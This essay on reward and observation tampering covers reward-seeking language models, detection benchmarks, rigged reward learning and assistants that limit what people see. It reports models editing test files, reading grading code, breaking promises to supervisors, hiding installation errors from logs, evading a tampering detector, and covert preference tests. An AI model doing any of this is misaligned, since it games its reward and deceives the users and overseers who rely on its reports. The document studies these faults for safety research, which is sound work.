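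An agent can gain by tampering with the evidence about its goal if this gives it a goal that is easier to reach. For example, a chess-playing agent might give a probability of 2/3 to the theory that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the theory that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at +1, it will become certain that losing is good, because only that theory fits a loss followed by a reward of +1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

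The solution is a constraint on which actions the agent may take. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, taking account of any tampering. Let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the true utility of that state is $r$, according to the agent's present beliefs about what people value. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every $r$,

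$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

If the agent fixes the sensor at +1, it is certain to read +1 after a loss, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth +1, so the constraint rules out fixing the sensor. With a working sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

Good's theorem depends on updated beliefs averaging to the original belief. The constraint imposes the same condition on beliefs about value, so the agent can't choose an action in order to push those beliefs in a particular direction. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. The constraint also has a considerable advantage over a blacklist, because no one has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

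The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is intact, and how to arrange this in general is an open problem. In a toy model with ten possible utility functions, Everitt and Hutter worked out $C$ from two states in which they knew the sensor was intact. The constrained agent then mostly had only untampered states to choose from, while an ordinary agent always chose the tampered sensor with the highest reading.

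The incentive to tamper can also return if the agent's list of possible utility functions includes one that values a high reading for its own sake. Every reward fits that function, tampered or not. An agent that gives the function enough weight will tamper with the sensor because it has concluded that people want high readings.

### Separating feedback from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent learns but not its goal. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. It then updates its policy using only that rating.

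Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that gets ratings for the action it has just taken will see 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and will learn to tamper. Suppose instead that the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and that it tampers half the time. The extra 10 then arrives equally often whichever action it asks about, so it raises both average ratings by 5 and can't affect which is higher. The average is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to work.

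In the experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D room. Physical blocks in the room carried the feedback, and an agent could move them. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback received differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
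| Ratings of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident, so the decoupled agent did as well as could be expected. A second version, using a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12 percent. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because agents that learn from ratings maximize only the next rating. They tampered when they had the opportunity but didn't seek out more opportunities.

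The detector worked almost perfectly on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. This makes it risky to rely on penalties.

The guarantee requires that tampering affect all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. An action that raised only its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that the action is good, would violate this requirement. The supervisor also has to judge actions that nobody has carried out. The experiment avoided this problem by using a neural network trained on the true rewards to rate actions.

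### What every remedy takes on trust

An agent that evaluates the state of the world as described by its model still learns that model from its observations. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely. In one, the road is clear and the camera works. In the other, the road is busy and the camera is stuck on a picture of a clear road. Both worlds produce the same pictures, so by Bayes' rule the agent will still consider them equally likely however long it watches. If someone had covered the lens before training began, the agent might never consider the second world.

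Each method therefore depends on a reliable channel at some point. The agent in the grid can learn where the diamond is because its view starts out clear. Everitt and Hutter's method requires a few states in which the sensor is certainly intact. Decoupled feedback relies instead on the supervisor, who needs a true picture of the situation to rate actions accurately. These methods can remove an agent's reason to damage a working channel, but they can't fix a faulty one. That requires something outside the channel, such as a second sensor that doesn't share its faults.

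### Reward-seeking in trained language models

The grid and the apple room were built to make tampering possible. Evidence about language models mostly concerns the earlier question of whether they pursue the reward at all when it conflicts with what people want. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards doing the task, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task.

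Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader liked one style of code and users liked another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the copies then wrote code showed whose preference the model followed. The grader and users had to have opposite preferences because a model told only about the grader's might infer that users shared them.

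They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little.

Another test had more at stake than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

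| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

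This is weak evidence of observation tampering. The experiment changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether their behavior changed accordingly. A model that breaks a promise to finish a task hasn't altered any sensor or test. In terms of the diagram, the results suggest that reward is part of what these models pursue, so a path from action to sensor setting to reward would matter to their choices. The results don't show that the models look for such a path or take it when they find one.

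Two other models in the study come closer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on programming tasks with automatic tests, rewarding any accepted solution, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. That is tampering with a measurement, though it is nearer to rewriting the reward program than to covering the lens. In one of them, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Both models that learned to tamper therefore shifted more than their originals, but the size of the increase differed greatly.

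Some versions of o3 also searched for and read the grading program in up to a third of runs on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading a grader is an information-gathering action that changes no sensor, but it isn't a safety behavior.

### Detecting tampered measurements

If designers can't remove the incentive to tamper, they can try to detect the tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of test cases for this. In one, short programs act on a virtual vault that starts with a diamond inside, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. In some cases the diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate that it is still there.

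A detector can train on 5,000 simple programs whose measurements are known to be right, and on 20,000 harder, unlabeled ones, a tenth of which are fakes. It must then rank real diamonds above fakes. A detector can do perfectly on the simple programs by learning to predict the measurements, but this is useless on the fakes. The methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did worse than a detector trained with the true answers. The researchers wrote the fakes into the data themselves, so the results don't show how well a detector would do against a model that had learned to tamper.

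A model might also detect on its own that someone has altered its inputs. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed the output of 19 language models while they were still writing an answer. All 19 assigned lower probability to the text after the change, and an agent could use such a drop as a signal to call a person. Almost none of the models reported the change, however, and when one did mention something odd, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke.

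*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted text into the conversation histories of 14 models and asked them to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its replies, although some could identify the inserted text when asked directly. In both studies the tampering came from outside the model, so neither is evidence that models tamper. They do suggest that an agent would usually treat an altered record as sound, even when it could tell that something was wrong.

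## Can asking turn into manipulating the person who answers?

When an agent asks a person a question, that person becomes part of its observation channel, like a camera or a log file. The agent can word the question to get a more favorable answer, just as it can tamper with a sensor to get a more favorable reading.

Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether a customer wants a parcel left at the front door or the back. It gets a reward of 10 for using the door the customer names, minus 1 for the trip to the front or 5 for the longer trip to the back. If it asks "Which door?", half of all customers say the front, and its average reward is 7. If it asks "The front is fine, isn't it?", 90 percent say yes, and its average reward is 8.6. The robot learns less about what customers want by asking the leading question, but it gets a higher reward because the reward depends on which door they name.

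### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. In general, a learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations.

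The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which goal it will end up with. Formally, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point onwards. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child picks its own goal by picking whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 under either goal, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

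A leading question can also rig the process. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting authorized users and checks authorization by asking for a password. Armstrong and colleagues point out that such a bot has an incentive to give the password away while asking for it.

Unriggability is close to the condition that Everitt and Hutter imposed on beliefs about value, and it doesn't rule out all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can swap its two possible goals, a win for white and a win for black, so that it must make its opponent win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

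A stricter condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ says which goal is right in each possible environment $\mu$, and

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. If each parent answers independently at random, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has an even chance of either goal no matter which parent it asks, but when the parents would give different answers, its choice of parent decides the goal.

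Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with the father one step away and the mother two. Each step subtracts 0.1, and the mother's answer counts as the right one. The last column gives the true value for an agent that instead pursues whatever the mother would say:

| Answers | What the agent learns to do | Value by its own calculation | True value | Uninfluenceable agent |
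|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each at random | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent gives each goal a probability of one half until it asks. It already knows that asking would make the harder goal certain, so it stays away from both parents. An agent may therefore ask few questions because it expects answers it would rather not have.

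The uninfluenceable agent uses a counterfactual, the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. The same idea works for the parcel if the robot earns the 10 only at the door the customer would have named if asked "Which door?" The leading question now gets a false "front" from 40 percent of customers, so following the answers earns only 4.6 on average, compared with 7 for the neutral question. The robot therefore has a reason to ask fairly, because it needs good evidence.

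The designer still has to define what counts as asking and which wording is neutral. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because designers want to be able to correct a goal they got wrong.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of results, a program learns to predict their preferences, and the AI learns to produce results that the program rates highly. Each comparison is a question to a person, and the AI's behavior affects what the person sees before answering.

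*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people see only part of an AI's work. In one example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the person sees. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried, and so values the outcome at −3.

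| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Ordinary training favors hiding the errors because it treats the person's judgment as if they had seen everything. This incentive would disappear if the person were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure, because silence would then look worse to them than an error message.

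Lang and colleagues call this fault *deceptive inflation*. The AI makes its work look better by causing the person to overestimate it. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the AI sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the person sees. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't will then have at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

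Training can account for the person's limited view if the designer knows what the person believes after each observation. In four small simulated cases, this kind of training led to the best policy in three, while ordinary training failed in all four. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so the person's choices couldn't reveal how much they minded the hiding. Real people's beliefs are also much harder to write down than a simulated person's.

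### What questions do to people

A question can change what a person remembers. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which participants watched footage of an armed robbery. Some then answered misleading questions, such as whether there was a security camera near where the robbers parked their car. About a third of them later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, although there was no car. The false memory was still there a week later.

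Wording may also affect preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which changing the wording of two items, but not their meaning, moved the average ratings by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only 15 people took part, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

Even fair questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with recommendations from an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two neutral questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

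| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The answers that followed questions fitted people's preferences better, which is a good reason to accept more of the correct answers but not more of the faulty ones. Among participants who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted an answer whose fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the fault was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23 percent of cases when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and in 37 percent when it was elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that people who had just discussed the installation assumed the assistant had got it right.

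The participants faced no consequences from their choices, and the researchers prepared the questions and answers in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that any assistant asks questions in order to make people less wary. But training an assistant to maximize accepted answers would reward that effect, so the assistant could gain from asking a question even if it ignored the reply.

### An assistant that shares the person's goals

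Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, find that an assistant can have reason to restrict what a person sees even if it wants exactly what the person wants. In their model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and each may see things the other can't.

*Observation interference* is an action that leaves the person with less informative observations than another action would, even though both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One observation is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the world. For example, a list with three lines removed is less informative than the full list, because someone could make it from the full list but couldn't recover the missing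 lines from it alone.

An assistant with the right goal often has reason to reveal more. Suppose it installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns the log on, even though it may show that the installation failed. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. Each of the three cases below violates an assumption behind this result.

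#### Hiding options to pass on what it knows

A person asks a computer which of ten versions of CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics processors, they can install. The person sees which versions are available, while an assistant sees which are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list.

The assistant's best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If only one of four available versions is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. With the shortened list, they always succeed, even if they don't know the assistant has changed it.

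Each removal counts as interference if judged alone, because the person could have produced the shorter list from the longer one. But if the person knows that the assistant removes a version exactly when it is incompatible, they can learn from the shorter list which available versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. They still can't tell whether a missing version was unavailable or incompatible, as they could with the full list. Each list provides information that the other lacks, so the policy as a whole isn't interference.

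Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, without interference at this level. Much as in Good's theorem, this is because a person can always ignore extra information. But the result holds only if the person responds in the best possible way, and in the next two cases they don't.

#### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

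A person is choosing between two computers built around ordinary processors (CPUs), one with an Intel processor and the other with an AMD. The person cares a little about the brand, but much more about whether a computer is built around CPUs or graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant doesn't know these preferences, and will later have to choose between a CPU computer and a GPU computer for the person.

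If the assistant shows the real choice, it learns only about brands. It can instead make one of the CPU computers look like a GPU computer and watch which one the person picks. In the paper's version, the preferred brand is worth 1 now, and the preferred type of computer is worth 10 later. If every combination of preferences is equally likely and an open question costs $c$, the averages are:

| Assistant's method | Now | Later | Total |
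|---|---|---|---|
| Show the real choice and guess later | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguise one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Ask openly | 1 | 10 | 11 − $c$ |

The disguise halves the present payoff because the person no longer chooses by brand. It is better than guessing, but it is better than an open question only if asking the question reduces the payoff by more than 0.5. The assistant is hiding facts about the computers to get information for itself, so the disguise isn't a harmless way of passing on information, even if the person knows the assistant's policy.

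#### Showing a summary to someone who makes mistakes

In the third case, a person must run a command with one of two settings. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that indicates only which setting is better.

A perfectly rational person would choose correctly with either. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that the person chooses the better of two options with probability

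$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in expected value between the options. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. (The off-switch game used $\beta$ the other way round, for noise.) A person who reads only the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. With $\beta = 1$:

| What the person reads | Difference they see | Chance of the better setting | Average value |
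|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The full page averages (6.99 + 0.73) / 2 = 3.86. The summary does better by less than 2 percent, so the assistant should show the summary. The page makes the person slightly more careful when the choice matters a lot, but far more careless when it matters little.

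It also depends on how the person makes mistakes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full page is worth about 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because a very unreliable person needs to know when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't include the length of the text. An assistant that used this argument to decide what to show would need a good estimate of how the person makes mistakes.

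### When the incentive disappears

| Interference | What removes the incentive | Does it remain interference if the person knows the whole policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding incompatible versions | The assistant can tell the person everything it has observed | No |
| Disguising a computer | The two can exchange messages freely, or the person signals the preference through an ordinary choice | Yes |
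| Showing the summary | The person chooses without mistakes | Yes |

In the second row, the person would have to follow a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs", even if they liked the second one better. This earns the same 10.5 as the disguise, but few people would think of it. Messages are a more realistic solution. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send messages freely, some best pair of policies involves no interference, and the person can take what they see at face value. This covers the first two rows but doesn't help with the summary, where neither side has private information to share and the problem comes from the person's mistakes.

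Emmons and colleagues expect interference in practice, even though most assistants can exchange messages with their users, because the proof assumes that communication takes no time or effort. Real messages take both to read, and the person and the assistant sometimes misunderstand each other. Assistants also search the web and return only a summary, so people often don't see what was left out.

In one simulation, a person chooses among five products, each with one attribute they can see and another they can't. An assistant knows the second attribute for some of the products and can hide any of the five. When it knew none of these attributes, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more of them it knew, the more products it had to hide to maximize that payoff. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, leaving the person no choice.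 An assistant that underestimates its user could therefore take over the user's decisions while trying to help.

### Weighing a covert test

The disguised computer is a covert test of someone's preferences, and by the payoffs above it is worth doing when asking openly would lower the payoff by more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues defend the example by pointing out that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking about each one would be cumbersome. But the assistant could reuse the answer to one open question in later decisions, just as it reuses the result of the covert test, so having many decisions is no reason to prefer the disguise. The disguise is better only when the present choice matters so little that spoiling it lowers the payoff less than asking one question would.

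A better argument for the test is that people's descriptions of themselves may not predict their choices. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. If so, the assistant may learn something from watching a choice that it wouldn't learn from a conversation. But the choice doesn't have to be fake. The assistant could say "Neither of these is a GPU computer, but which would you pick if the first one were?" People may answer a hypothetical question less carefully than they make a real choice, but they won't leave with a false belief about the computer they picked.

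The calculation omits that false belief, which may lead the person to plan the week's work around a GPU computer that doesn't exist. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) give an AI interviewer an objective that rewards covering topics and subtracts a penalty for each question. The penalty is a sensible way to avoid tiring people, but an assistant that counted only the burden of questions would assign no penalty to a covert test. Anugraha et al. note that designers could add ethical constraints to the objective.

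Researchers run covert tests on people under rules that an assistant could follow. In the *Is That Clear?* experiment, which an ethics committee had approved, participants consented to take part without knowing that some answers contained deliberate errors, and the researchers told them about each error afterwards. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), people gave consent and judged interview questions before learning that an AI had written them. Both deceptions were brief. When an autonomous car probes a distracted driver by edging into their lane, the driver gets none of these protections.

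An assistant could ask in advance for permission to disguise an occasional low-stakes choice, and reveal each disguise before the person relies on it. If the person knows that one in 20 of the GPU computers on the list is fake, they can still form accurate beliefs by treating each as 95 percent likely to be real. But they must also doubt the 19 real ones, which is a considerable drawback when the benefit is one fewer question.

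Without that permission, the assistant should ask openly or accept some uncertainty. The case for the covert test depends on the assistant wanting what the person wants, which the person usually can't check. An assistant steering them towards the answer it prefers could show them the same false list.
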